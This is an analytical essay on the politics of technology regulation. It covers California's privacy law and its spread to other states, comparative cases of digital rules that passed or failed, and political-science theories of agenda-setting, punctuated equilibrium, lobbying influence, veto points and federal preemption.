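A sponsor can withdraw an initiative until the state finalises the ballot, which it did on 28 June in 2018. Mactaggart offered to withdraw his if the legislature passed a similar law first. Legislators had good reason to accept, because an ordinary law would be much easier to amend than a voter-approved initiative, which also suited the companies. Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran (2021), in *Catalyzing Privacy Law*, explain that changing the initiative after voters approved it would have taken 70 percent of each house, and only changes that furthered its purpose would have been allowed.

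Mactaggart also gave up the initiative's provision letting people sue over any violation, and the final law let them sue only over data breaches. Both houses passed it unanimously on the day of the deadline, and the governor signed it less than two hours later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Negotiating and name-calling as California lawmakers head off ballot battles* (2018). IAPP (2018) reported that a month earlier, Mactaggart had thought the ballot was the only way to get a privacy law.

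The deadline worked because missing it would have left legislators and companies with an outcome they liked less. The start of California's law in January 2020 put less pressure on Congress because companies could tolerate that law and Democrats liked it.

In the same week, the soda industry used the same tactic as the privacy advocates. It withdrew an initiative that would have made all local taxes harder to raise, and in return the legislature banned new local soda taxes for 12 years. Assemblyman Jim Wood compared the week's bargaining to extortion.

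During 2019, companies repeatedly backed bills to weaken the privacy law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With Prop. 24, California is trying to rewrite the rules* (2020). Mactaggart responded with a second initiative, which voters approved in November 2020. The initiative created the state privacy agency that later opposed the 2022 federal bill.

### Twenty-two more states

After California passed its comprehensive privacy law, no other state passed one in 2019 or 2020. *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report 2025* (Fazlioglu, 2025) counts two new state laws in 2021, two in 2022, seven in 2023, seven in 2024 and none in the first half of 2025. Louisiana, Oklahoma, Alabama and Vermont passed laws in the first half of 2026, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). That makes 23 states, including California. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation,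 also counts Florida, whose law is narrower.

These states passed their laws without a ballot threat. Chander and colleagues suggest that companies that already had to obey California's law had less reason to fight a similar one elsewhere. Legislators had also copied California before. A 2003 California law requires companies to tell people when their data is stolen. When thieves reached the records of nearly 145,000 people across the country through the data broker ChoicePoint, the company at first notified only 35,000 Californians. Public outcry forced it to notify the rest. Dozens of states soon passed notification laws, and all fifty now have one.

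The article expected other states to copy California's privacy law as well, partly because its text was short and simple. Many states instead chose a text that companies preferred. MultiState describes the laws of Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island as mostly following Virginia's 2021 law, which Amazon and Microsoft supported and which gives individuals no right to sue. California's law made privacy laws easier to pass elsewhere, but it had less influence on their strength.

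### Comparing successes and failures

Five features might explain why some rules arrive: a narrow scope, an identifiable victim, an industry that wants the rule, a single decision-maker or deadline that forces action, and no fight over preemption. "Partly" means that companies disagreed with one another, accepted the rule only on conditions, or preferred it to something worse. In the preemption column, it means that lawmakers settled a dispute by compromise. The table omits the state laws that followed California's because they differ too much from one another.

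| Rule | Narrow scope | Identifiable victim | Industry wanted it | Forced decision | No preemption fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arrived** | | | | | |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| GENIUS Act | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
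| GDPR | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Digital Services Act | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Digital Markets Act | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| **Did not arrive** | | | | | |
| US federal privacy bills | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Self-driving car bills | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| American Innovation and Choice Online Act | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
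| ePrivacy Regulation | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The Digital Markets Act and the American Innovation and Choice Online Act have identical entries for the five features and dealt with much the same conduct by many of the same companies, but only the European one passed. So the five features cannot be the whole explanation, and where lawmakers take up a proposal matters a great deal. The EU and California passed broad laws, while Congress passed only narrow ones.

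In Congress, having identifiable victims does little to explain which bills passed. Grieving parents have campaigned for the Kids Online Safety Act for years, but it has not been enacted, while the stablecoin law passed without comparable victims. Narrow scope looks necessary but is not enough, because three of the four American failures were also narrow. Industry support alone was not enough either, since the self-driving bills failed even though carmakers wanted them.

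The four federal laws that passed differ most clearly from the failed bills in combining three features. They were narrow, faced no strong opposition from the main companies they regulated, and had no unresolved dispute over whether they would override state law. None of the failed bills had all three. The federal privacy bills were broad, and the self-driving bills would have overridden state rules. Meta and Google opposed the Kids Online Safety Act, and the largest platforms fought the self-preferencing bill.

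The effect of a forced decision is harder to judge because California's law is the only example. That law passed despite its broad scope and opposition from companies, which suggests that a real deadline is powerful.

This pattern was found with hindsight in eight American federal cases, and with five features to choose from, some combination was likely to fit. Cause and effect may also run the other way. Sponsors cut a bill down and make concessions to its opponents to get it passed, so a successful bill can look uncontroversial at the end even if it was controversial at first.

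### The cases people remember

People write more about failed predictions, such as the privacy law expected in 2019, than about rules that arrive on time without much argument, so the failures are easier to find. In December 2022, as the federal privacy and self-preferencing bills were about to lapse, Congress passed the INFORM Consumers Act as part of a spending bill. The act requires online marketplaces to verify the identity of high-volume sellers, and it took effect six months later.

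Other gaps in the record make regulation look more likely than it is. Most bills die in committee, and nobody remembers them as failures because nobody expected them to pass. Famous laws such as the GDPR also get far more attention than proposals that disappeared. Neither the eight laws in the first table nor the failures can give a base rate. Calculating one would require choosing cases before knowing how they ended, for example by following every technology bill that cleared a committee in a given Congress.

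Rules can also turn out stricter than expected without any new law. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000. The actual share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from a group that studies the future of AI, attributes the shortfall to a "regulatory ratchet", in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding requirements until new plants were no longer economical.

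Utilities were already cancelling orders for nuclear plants before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, because demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis and high interest rates made plants expensive. Safety rules also became much stricter, but the regulator imposed most of them under powers it already had, so a count of new statutes would miss most of this change.

The legal researcher Matthijs Maas makes the related argument that we undercount the technologies that governments or companies chose to hold back, because a weapon that exists is much easier to notice than one that was never built. When people come across an abandoned project, they often assume that it would never have worked, even where fear of the risks or of public reaction played a part. Historians can still list many cases of restraint. Most of the 31 to 38 countries that considered or started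 nuclear weapons programmes gave them up, and the United States never built the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed.

Maas's list also has a selection problem, because Maas searched for cases of restraint, and cost or political infighting ended some of the projects. Maas also warns against assuming that AI will follow the same path. Past restraint was easier when a technology had a single owner and no profitable uses during its development, but AI has many owners and sells well.

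Many of the cases did not involve a binding rule. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. A forecaster who correctly predicted that no ban would come could still have wrongly expected these countries to have the weapons.

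## Why does policy stand still for years and then change suddenly?

Narrow scope, willing companies and a settled preemption question help explain which digital rules Congress passed, but not why it passed them when it did. Political scientists have studied such timing since the 1970s, mostly through American cases outside technology, such as crime, nuclear power and the federal budget. They start with attention, because lawmakers face far more problems than they can attend to.

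Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems get lawmakers' attention and others do not. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes it from policy adoption, in which officials choose one of several competing ideas and formally make it policy. American privacy law reached the agenda in 2019, with committee hearings and many bills, but was never adopted.

### How public attention rises and fades

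The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that Americans rarely pay close attention to one domestic problem for long, even when it is serious and nobody has solved it. Downs called the pattern the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages, which almost always come in the same order:

1. In the pre-problem stage, the harm exists and some experts are alarmed, but most people haven't noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they are later, when the public cares.
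2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm follow, often after dramatic events such as the riots in American cities between 1965 and 1967. Politicians promise that they can solve the problem quickly.
3. People then realise the cost of progress. A solution is expensive, and many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Cars produce smog, for example, but millions of people want to keep driving.
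4. Interest gradually declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and others are bored. By then another problem is usually going through its own alarmed discovery.
5. In the post-problem stage, attention stays low, with occasional revivals. The agencies and programmes that governments created during the excitement mostly survive.

Downs gave the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the Johnson administration set up for its War on Poverty, as an example of an agency that survived after its issue lost public attention. It was still operating in 1972, when poverty was no longer a leading public issue. Congress abolished the office's successor in 1981, but Head Start, a preschool programme the office had run, continued for decades afterwards.

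Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. Those that do tend to hurt a minority, usually less than 15 percent of the population, and to come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few. They are also not exciting enough to hold an audience once the dramatic pictures stop.

The American privacy debate of 2018 and 2019 fits the sequence quite well. Senators wrote bills after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, and by the summer of 2019 both parties had learned what they would have to give up to pass one. The debate fits the three conditions less well because companies collect data about nearly everyone, so the people affected are not a minority, although few of them notice much harm on any given day.

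*Up and Down with Ecology* bases its issue-attention cycle on examples. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the cycle with data on federal organisations and found that their activity peaked either when public concern was highest or in the period immediately afterwards. Governments do act on public concern but may act slightly late, so a few quiet months after a scandal do not show that the government will not act.

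### Three streams and a window

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why officials take some subjects seriously and neglect others. He drew on 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979, according to SuperSummary's guide to the book. The resulting theory describes three streams of activity that run largely independently.

In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem, perhaps because of a new statistic or a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists draft, criticise and revise proposals, often for years. The politics stream consists of elections, changes in the national mood and campaigns by organised groups. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe the theory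 as meant for situations where people can think about the same problem in more than one way, which is true of most arguments about technology.

Some policy windows open on a known date, such as when a new government takes office, and others open without warning. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* summarises Kingdon's reasons why they close. People may believe the problem has been fixed, or decide the effort is going nowhere. A crisis may pass, a key official may leave, or the specialists may fail to settle on a single proposal.

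Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves on before anyone has had time to design a solution, so the solution usually has to exist beforehand. They add that many windows for policy change open, and most close before anyone can use them.

Congress passed a children's privacy law in 1998, when a recognised problem, a narrow bill and a spending bill to attach it to came together within five months. In 2019 both parties recognised the privacy problem but had no single proposal that both could support.

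### What a scandal can and cannot do

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or scandal that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events. Officials and the public learn of a disaster at about the same time, so groups that benefit from public indifference have little chance to manage the news. Congress had argued for more than a decade over who should pay for oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

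Birkland also found that an event has more effect when organised advocates are ready to use it. Engineers and earth scientists used earthquakes to press for safety programmes. No comparable group used hurricanes this way, and hurricanes led to less debate about prevention.

In these European and American cases, the effect of a sudden event seems to have depended on the legislation already under consideration. The draft GDPR was 17 months old when Snowden's revelations came out, so privacy advocates had a text to defend. When the fatal Uber accident happened in Arizona, the self-driving bills before Congress would have relaxed some safety standards, so the accident helped the bills' opponents.

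A scandal can help pass a law that has little to do with it. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in late 2001 after using questionable accounting to report enormous profits. One of the first laws to benefit from the scandal restricted donations to political parties, though there was no sign that such donations had caused the fraud, according to Jones and Baumgartner (2005) in *The Politics of Attention*. Legislators wanted to avoid any suspicion that they had been bought, and a stalled campaign finance bill from Senators John McCain and Russ Feingold passed the Senate with exactly 60 votes.

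### How a settled image keeps policy still

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to use one theory to explain why policy stays nearly still for long periods and then changes in large jumps. They called it punctuated equilibrium, a name they borrowed from a theory in evolutionary biology.

A legislature as a whole can consider only one or a few major issues at a time, so it hands the rest to small communities of specialists, made up of subcommittee members, agency staff and interest groups. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) explains that this lets a government handle thousands of issues at once. The specialists bargain with one another and make small adjustments but rarely big ones, partly because few outsiders are watching.

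Baumgartner and Jones call such a community a policy monopoly when one interest dominates it. The monopoly depends on a friendly institution with authority over the issue, and on an image of the issue that the public accepts. As long as outsiders share that image, they see no reason to get involved, and the institution can absorb or deflect complaints. This is negative feedback, which works like a thermostat correcting each change in temperature.

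Nuclear power is Baumgartner and Jones's best-known case. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), they recall that in 1955 Americans expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter". Two decades later, the public was just as sure that nuclear power was dangerous. In the early years, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and a single joint committee of Congress oversaw the commission.

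Opponents then began to describe reactors as a danger to health and the environment, and took that image to courts, state regulators and other committees of Congress. In the theory, these bodies are venues, meaning places where someone has the authority to decide. In the new venues, opponents got the hearing that the old one had refused them. The hearings produced more press coverage of the risks, which brought in more opponents and more venues. This is positive feedback, in which each change makes a further change more likely. In 1974 Congress broke up the commission and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in 1977 it abolished the joint committee.

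The new institutions remained after most people had stopped paying attention, which helps explain how nuclear safety rules kept getting stricter with few new statutes. A forecaster who looks only at the sudden change will miss the steady work that a new agency does afterwards.

Moving to a larger venue can also backfire. Immigrant-rights groups in several European countries won cases in national courts, but their opponents then took the issue to the EU level and weakened those victories.

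Federal crime policy shows how quickly the feedback can work. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, congressional hearings on crime and the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled, after inflation, between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues do not claim to know which rose first or caused the others. Afterwards the three trends stopped moving together, and crime policy returned to the specialists.

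Federal crime spending did not rise and fall with the amount of crime. It stayed flat through the 1970s while crime rose, then grew rapidly in the 1980s and 1990s while crime fell.

### Enron and a vote that reversed in three months

The accounting law that followed the Enron scandal is a good case for studying a sudden policy change, because Congress voted on much the same question before and after the change.

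For most of the 1990s, a small group of specialists supervised company accounting, and few other people cared. Regulators noticed problems by the middle of the decade and proposed stricter auditing rules with President Clinton's support, but Congress rejected them. In 2001, President Bush appointed a lawyer who had represented large accounting firms to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees company accounts. The lawyer promised an "accountant-friendly agency".

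After Enron collapsed, Senator Paul Sarbanes wrote a strict bill and Representative Michael Oxley a much weaker one. In April 2002 House Democrats tried to send Oxley's bill back to be strengthened but lost 205 to 222, and the House passed the weak version. In June the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted that it had falsified its accounts, and share prices fell for weeks. In July the Senate passed the Sarbanes bill 97 to 0. The House accepted a final text close to the Senate's 423 to 3, and the president signed it within a week.

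No election took place between April and July, and members' general views on regulation had presumably not changed. Jones and Baumgartner argue that the question in April was mainly how much government should interfere in business, which divided the parties. By July a vote was also about whether to tolerate corporate fraud, and almost nobody wanted to vote for tolerating it. Even Phil Gramm, a retiring Republican senator who had strongly criticised the bill, did not vote against it.

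Other companies had collapsed in disgrace since the 1930s without causing a reform of this size. Jones and Baumgartner admit that it is "somewhat of a mystery" why Enron became a major issue exactly when it did.

### Friction, and the shape of yearly changes

Later work by the same researchers put less weight on images and more on friction, meaning the costs and procedures that keep pressure for change from immediately becoming policy. Some friction comes from officials' limited ability to notice problems, make sense of them and work out responses. The rest comes from institutional rules, such as the Senate's 60-vote threshold. Friction delays action until pressure is strong enough to overcome it, and then policy changes a lot at once.

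Jones and Baumgartner tested this idea on about 60 categories of federal spending, such as highways, land conservation and elementary education. For each category, they calculated how much the money Congress committed changed from year to year, after inflation. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), a study of 98 lobbying issues, charts such changes from 1948 to 2000.

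Most changes were small. The most common was growth of a little over 4 percent, and many fell between a cut of 4 percent and a rise of 12 percent. But in 75 cases a category grew by more than 130 percent in a single year. With 60 categories over 52 years, there were at most about 3,100 yearly changes, so at least one in about 40 was that large. Cuts of 25 percent were not unusual either.

In a normal distribution, or bell curve, most values are near the average, moderate differences are common, and extreme ones almost never happen. Adult height follows this pattern. The spending data are leptokurtic, which means they have a tall, narrow peak of tiny changes, fewer moderate changes than a bell curve with the same overall spread, and far more extreme changes, known as "fat tails".

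The shape of the distribution matters because it tests incrementalism, an older theory of budgeting. In that theory, officials start from last year's budget and adjust it slightly, because small mistakes are easy to reverse and stable expectations make bargaining easier. If they adjust each programme in proportion to the information they receive, each yearly change is the sum of many small influences, and such sums tend to form a bell curve. Jones and Baumgartner therefore treat any other shape as evidence against steady, proportionate adjustment. Incrementalism fits most programmes in most years, but it does not explain the unusually large changes.

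Fat tails could have at least two other causes. One is that the world itself changes abruptly, so that even a government that always responded in proportion would sometimes have to make huge changes. Wars and floods explain some of the jumps. They cannot explain why crime spending grew while crime fell, or why defence spending rose 25 percent between 1981 and 1984, when the United States was not at war and there was no evidence of a greater Soviet threat. Baumgartner and colleagues also report that hearings, newspaper coverage and newly introduced bills change less abruptly than enacted laws and budgets. If outside shocks were the only cause, the jumps should be about as sharp early in the political process as at the end, so the process itself seems to make them sharper.

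Pooling spending categories can also produce a tall peak and fat tails, even when each category follows its own bell curve, because some categories are stable and others, such as disaster relief, are volatile. This probably makes the pooled chart look more dramatic than the history of a typical programme. But single programmes show jumps too. Science spending rose sharply in the 1950s and income support in the early 1970s, and both commitments lasted.

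Researchers have found the same pattern in the budgets of American states, Texas school districts, Britain, Denmark, Germany, France and Belgium. American checks and balances can't be the only cause, since France is far more centralised. But institutions do seem to affect how strong the pattern is. American states with stronger governors have less extreme budget jumps, as the friction model predicts if a strong executive can push decisions through more easily.

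### A worked example

In a simple model, friction alone can produce long waits and sudden changes. Suppose pressure on a policy starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 each year with equal chance. Lawmakers do nothing until the pressure reaches +3, when they tighten the policy, or −3, when they loosen it. The pressure then returns to 0 and the process repeats.

The policy cannot change before year 3, and it can change only in odd-numbered years, because getting from 0 to 3 takes an odd number of steps. After any odd year without a change, the pressure is at +1 or −1. It has a one in four chance of reaching the threshold within the next two years, because it would have to move away from zero twice in a row.

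| Year | Chance that policy changes in that year | Chance that it has changed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 19% | 44% |
| 7 | 14% | 58% |
| 9 | 11% | 68% |
| Later than 9 | 32% | 100% |

The mean wait is 9 years, made up of one year to leave zero and then an average of four two-year periods. The median is 7 years, because a few very long waits pull the mean up. About one wait in 13 lasts more than 20 years.

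Over many repetitions these figures are regular, but nobody could predict the year of the next change. In this model, a long wait doesn't make a change more likely, so there is no basis for calling a law "overdue". If nothing has happened by year 15, the chance of a change in the next two years is still one in four.

Friction also makes the eventual change bigger. With no threshold, policy would move one step every year. With a threshold of 3, it doesn't move in about eight years out of nine and moves three steps in the other, assuming it moves as far as the pressure has built up. This is a crude version of the peak and the fat tails. The mean wait is the square of the threshold, so doubling the threshold to 6 would lengthen the wait from 9 years to 36.

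Someone who could observe the pressure would forecast better than someone who only counted years. When the pressure is at +2, policy has a one in two chance of changing in the following year. But the pressure is just as likely to fall back, and supporters of a bill will remember that the pressure reached +2.

The model is far simpler than politics. Nobody can measure political pressure in equal steps, and real pressure can build in one direction for years. If it does, a long wait is informative after all. To estimate a real bill's chances, a forecaster needs to know what happened to comparable bills.

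### What the critics say

The most common complaint about punctuated equilibrium is that it explains a jump after the event but cannot say when the next one will come. Baumgartner and colleagues agree, writing that "We cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations." They defend the theory as a way to predict patterns over many cases, much as earthquake researchers can estimate how often large earthquakes occur without naming the day. This defence is fair, but it means that only a large set of cases can count against the theory, because a single policy fits it whether the policy stays still or suddenly changes. Baumgartner and colleagues also concede that, as they extended the idea to more areas, it became "less a theory and more a framework".

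For any particular rule, a forecast of "no change next year" will usually be right. But a run of such correct forecasts is poor evidence that the change will never come. A steady rise in attention is also poor evidence that it will come when expected.

Findings about budgets also may not apply to regulation. Congress has to decide on spending every year and can raise or lower it by any amount. It never has to pass a privacy law, and a law either passes or doesn't, so a single rule will look like a jump whatever caused it. Researchers have found long quiet periods and sudden changes in drug review, gun control and environmental policy, mostly through case studies. Counts of new laws by topic also change more abruptly than counts of hearings, but they don't measure how strict the laws are. The budget evidence is a good reason to expect friction in any legislature, but it does not show how long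 a technology rule will take. Friction may well be greater in regulation, because nothing forces a yearly decision.

One problem with Kingdon's windows is that they are easiest to recognise afterwards. If researchers look for a window only when a law has passed, they will always find one. The claim that most windows close unused makes sense only if researchers can also identify windows that led to nothing. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) argues that Kingdon's theory is popular because its concepts are flexible enough to fit almost any case, but that this flexibility is also its weakness, and that most scholars apply the theory superficially.

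Forecasters can measure some of the conditions for sudden policy change in advance. Opinion polls, hearings and press coverage give dated evidence of attention, and anyone can check whether a written proposal exists and how many legislators have signed it. Some opportunities for change also have known dates, like the start of a new Congress in January 2027. But these signs don't show whether leaders will give a bill floor time. In 2022, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act passed committee 53 to 2 but never reached the House floor.

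### Attention to AI

Research on AI as a political issue tests what these theories claim about attention. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of English-language news in which coverage of generative AI spiked around major breakthroughs and policy debates. Attention to regulation and security rose and fell with the spikes. This pattern fits the issue-attention cycle, but the studies cover too short a period to show whether interest will fade for good.

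In their own research, they searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, company representatives 15, politicians 14, and campaign groups or mixed teams the rest. Newspapers choose which opinion pieces to print, so this is a rough measure of who leads a debate. Still, experts appear to have raised the issue while Swedish politicians were fairly quiet, and the binding rules came from another venue, the EU.

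The proposal for the AI Act was already 19 months old when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so excitement over ChatGPT did not prompt it. When public attention arrived, negotiators already had a text to work from, and they added duties for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. The Council gave its final approval less than 18 months after ChatGPT's release.

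## How do lobbying and veto points protect existing policy?

Even after a problem gets lawmakers' attention, people who prefer existing policy can defend it. The best evidence on how often they succeed comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change*, the 2009 study of 98 issues. Baumgartner and colleagues chose the issues at random to find out what normally happens, whereas journalists and scholars usually examine lobbying through famous cases.

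The researchers sampled organisations from the disclosure reports required for lobbying the federal government, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue to cross their desk. The answers ranged from permanent trade relations with China to the trade in bear organs. Between 1999 and 2002 the researchers interviewed 315 lobbyists and officials about the 98 issues this produced. They identified 214 sides, counting everyone who wanted the same outcome as one side, whether or not they worked together. They then followed each issue through two Congresses, or about four years.

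| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

After four years, policy had not changed on about 60 percent of the issues. Where it did change, the change was usually large. One change cut the sulphur allowed in petrol by 90 percent.

The chance of change also fell over time. Policy changed on 31 percent of the issues in the first two years, but on only 15 percent of the remaining 68 in the next two, probably because policy on the easier issues had already changed. So a bill's failure in one Congress does not make it more likely to pass in the next. These percentages are rough, because lobbying on about two thirds of the issues had begun at least two years before the study began.

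The 41 percent chance of change within four years is probably higher than the chance of new binding rules on technology. Lobbyists avoid hopeless causes, so the sample behind that figure left out proposals that nobody thought could succeed. It also included laws that Congress regularly renews, such as the farm bill, and changes that removed rules as well as ones that added them.

Public attention seems to have made policy change more likely, though the evidence is weak. Policy changed on 21 of the 64 issues with low or moderate attention and on 19 of the 34 with high attention. Baumgartner and colleagues could not rule out that this difference was due to chance.

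### Why the richer side often loses

According to Baumgartner and colleagues, resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful lobbying efforts. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted 52 percent of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so 47 percent of the time, both close to chance.

One reason is that rich and poor groups often join the same side. When telephone companies campaigned unsuccessfully against a 3 percent tax on phone service, they paid for everything but recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organisations to make the campaign seem to represent ordinary people.

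A strong push for change also tends to provoke a strong defence. The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, opposed a plan to let companies make cheap generic AIDS drugs for Africa. PhRMA's opponents included ACT UP, an activist group with no lobbyists. But ACT UP had many organised allies and PhRMA had few, so the two sides were much closer in resources than the two groups alone. After Congress dropped the plan, President Clinton put it into effect by executive order.

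One side had a large advantage in resources on only 19 issues. The richer side wanted change on 12 of them, and policy changed on five, almost exactly the rate for the whole sample. It defended existing policy on the other seven, and policy changed on one. Seven cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that money is more effective at preventing policy change than at producing it.

The researchers also estimated the effect of money with other factors held constant, comparing a side at the 20th percentile of resources with one at the 80th. Better-funded defenders of existing policy had a 94 percent chance of keeping it for two years, against 76 percent for poorer ones. Better-funded challengers had a 32 percent chance of winning some change, against 17 percent for poorer ones. Even well-funded challengers therefore failed about two times in three, and their advantage over poorer challengers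 had disappeared after four years.

The president's position mattered more than money. Defenders of existing policy had an 88 percent chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance if it was. When the administration defended existing policy, challengers' chance of winning any change fell from 24 percent to 6 percent.

### Why money still matters

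These results do not show that money is harmless, because existing policy already reflects what interest groups won by lobbying long before the study began. When the researchers were writing, American students borrowed from private banks and the federal government guaranteed the loans, so the banks earned fees at almost no risk. They benefited each time Congress left the system alone. Congress ended the arrangement in 2010.

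Technology companies often have this advantage without ever having lobbied for it, because a new product usually has no specific rules at first.

Money also affects which issues come up. The organisations that named the issues in the sample were richer than the other groups active on those issues. Almost nobody lobbied for the unemployed or for a higher minimum wage.

A vote count also doesn't show how hard a legislator tried. One lobbyist described an ally in Congress who voted the way the lobbyist wanted but would not try to persuade colleagues. The lobbyist thought the ally wanted donations from high-tech companies.

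The study may also understate the influence of money outside Congress. A Cato Institute review points out that the study's sample focused on Congress, while the political scientist Marcus Ethridge argues that interest groups have more influence over administrative agencies, where fewer outsiders are watching. The interviews also took place before 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling opened the way to unlimited election spending by companies, so the finding about campaign contributions may not hold for today's much larger sums.

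### Who organises, and against whom

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. Suppose a rule would be worth $5 a year to each of 200 million people and would cost five companies $100 million a year each. The total benefit is $1 billion a year and the total cost is $500 million. But hardly anyone will spend a day campaigning for $5, especially since they would get it even if they stayed at home, while each company has good reason to hire lobbyists. The rule could easily fail even though its benefits are twice its costs.

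The 98-issue study supports part of this. Citizens' groups did organise, and made up about a quarter of the advocates outside government. On the 16 issues where businesses alone faced citizens' groups allied with unions or professional associations, businesses won nine and lost seven. Olson's argument therefore seems better at explaining which groups organise than which organised groups win.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended the idea in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by asking who loses from a policy as well as who gains.

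| | A few gain a lot | Many gain a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay a lot** | Interest-group politics: two organised camps fight each other | Entrepreneurial politics: opponents organise, and supporters need a determined leader or a scandal |
| **Many pay a little** | Client politics: those who gain organise, and few others notice | Majoritarian politics: nobody has much reason to organise, so parties and public opinion decide |

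The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill to stop large platforms from favoring their own products and services, mostly fits the entrepreneurial type. The costs would have fallen on a few of the world's richest companies, while millions of shoppers would each have gained a little. The bill failed even though it had a determined leader in Amy Klobuchar and a long House investigation to draw attention to the problem.

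Some smaller companies that depended on the platforms also wanted the bill, which added an element of interest-group politics. Opponents ran advertisements claiming that it would break services people liked, such as Amazon Prime. If voters believed this, they would see themselves as losing from the bill rather than gaining. So a bill's place in Wilson's table depends partly on how campaigners portray it, and is hard to settle in advance.

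### Veto points and pivotal voters

Opponents can block a proposal by using their influence at a veto point, a stage at which one actor or group can stop it, such as a committee or a president's signature. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change as more people must agree to it and as their views grow further apart. A second legislative chamber that shares the first one's views adds little difficulty, but one with very different views may rule out every change.

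In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Keith Krehbiel makes the argument more precise by asking whose vote decides. Suppose the 100 senators are numbered by how strict they want a technology rule to be, from senator 1, who wants almost no regulation, to senator 100, who wants the strictest version. Existing policy is somewhere on the same scale, and each senator votes for the proposal or existing policy, whichever is closer to their preference.

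Suppose the 100 senators are ranked from 1 to 100 by how strict a rule they want, and existing policy matches the preference of senator 45. The 55 senators ranked above 45 want a stricter rule, but they are five votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, so policy stays where it is. Policy can't change from any point between 41 and 60, because fewer than 60 senators want to move it in either direction. If the president would veto a stricter rule, supporters need 67 votes, and the range widens to 34 to 60.

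If existing policy is at 20, a proposal at 50 would win 65 votes, and policy would jump 30 points at once. A law can reach such a position without any vote if a new technology makes it much weaker in practice. Enough senators would then want to replace it. An election can have the same effect by changing the senators' positions instead.

The model leaves out the leaders who decide which bills get a vote. In the model, someone would have brought the American Data Privacy and Protection Act to a vote of the full House, but the bill never got one.

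One of the 98 issues shows how much these gatekeepers matter. Unions had spent years asking for rules to protect workers from physical strain, and the Clinton administration issued them after the November 2000 election. Although the arguments had not changed, a Republican Congress revoked the rules within months, before they took effect. The new administration promised its own version but never produced one.

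### The preemption deadlock

In Krehbiel's model, senators disagree only about how strict a rule should be. American technology bills also raise the question of whether federal law should preempt state law, which divided Congress over privacy. Each camp ranks the possible outcomes differently.

| Outcome | Companies | States with strong laws and their allies |
|---|---|---|
| National law that replaces state laws | Best | Worst |
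| National law that lets states go further | Worst | Best |
| No national law | Second best | Second best |

If each camp can block the other's preferred bill, no national law passes. Both camps can sincerely want a law and still vote against every version on offer, so broad support for a federal privacy law in 2019 was a poor guide to whether Congress would pass one.

In principle, companies might accept a national law as strict as the strictest state law in return for a single set of rules. But a national law that replaces state rules also takes away the states' power to respond to later developments. Campaigners will therefore compare the offer with the laws they expect states to pass later, which could be much stricter than today's for a technology that changes quickly.

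New state laws give both sides more reason to hold their positions, as state privacy laws did, so it is hard to know whether the new laws make a compromise more likely. Lawmakers did compromise on stablecoins and, in the House, on children's safety.

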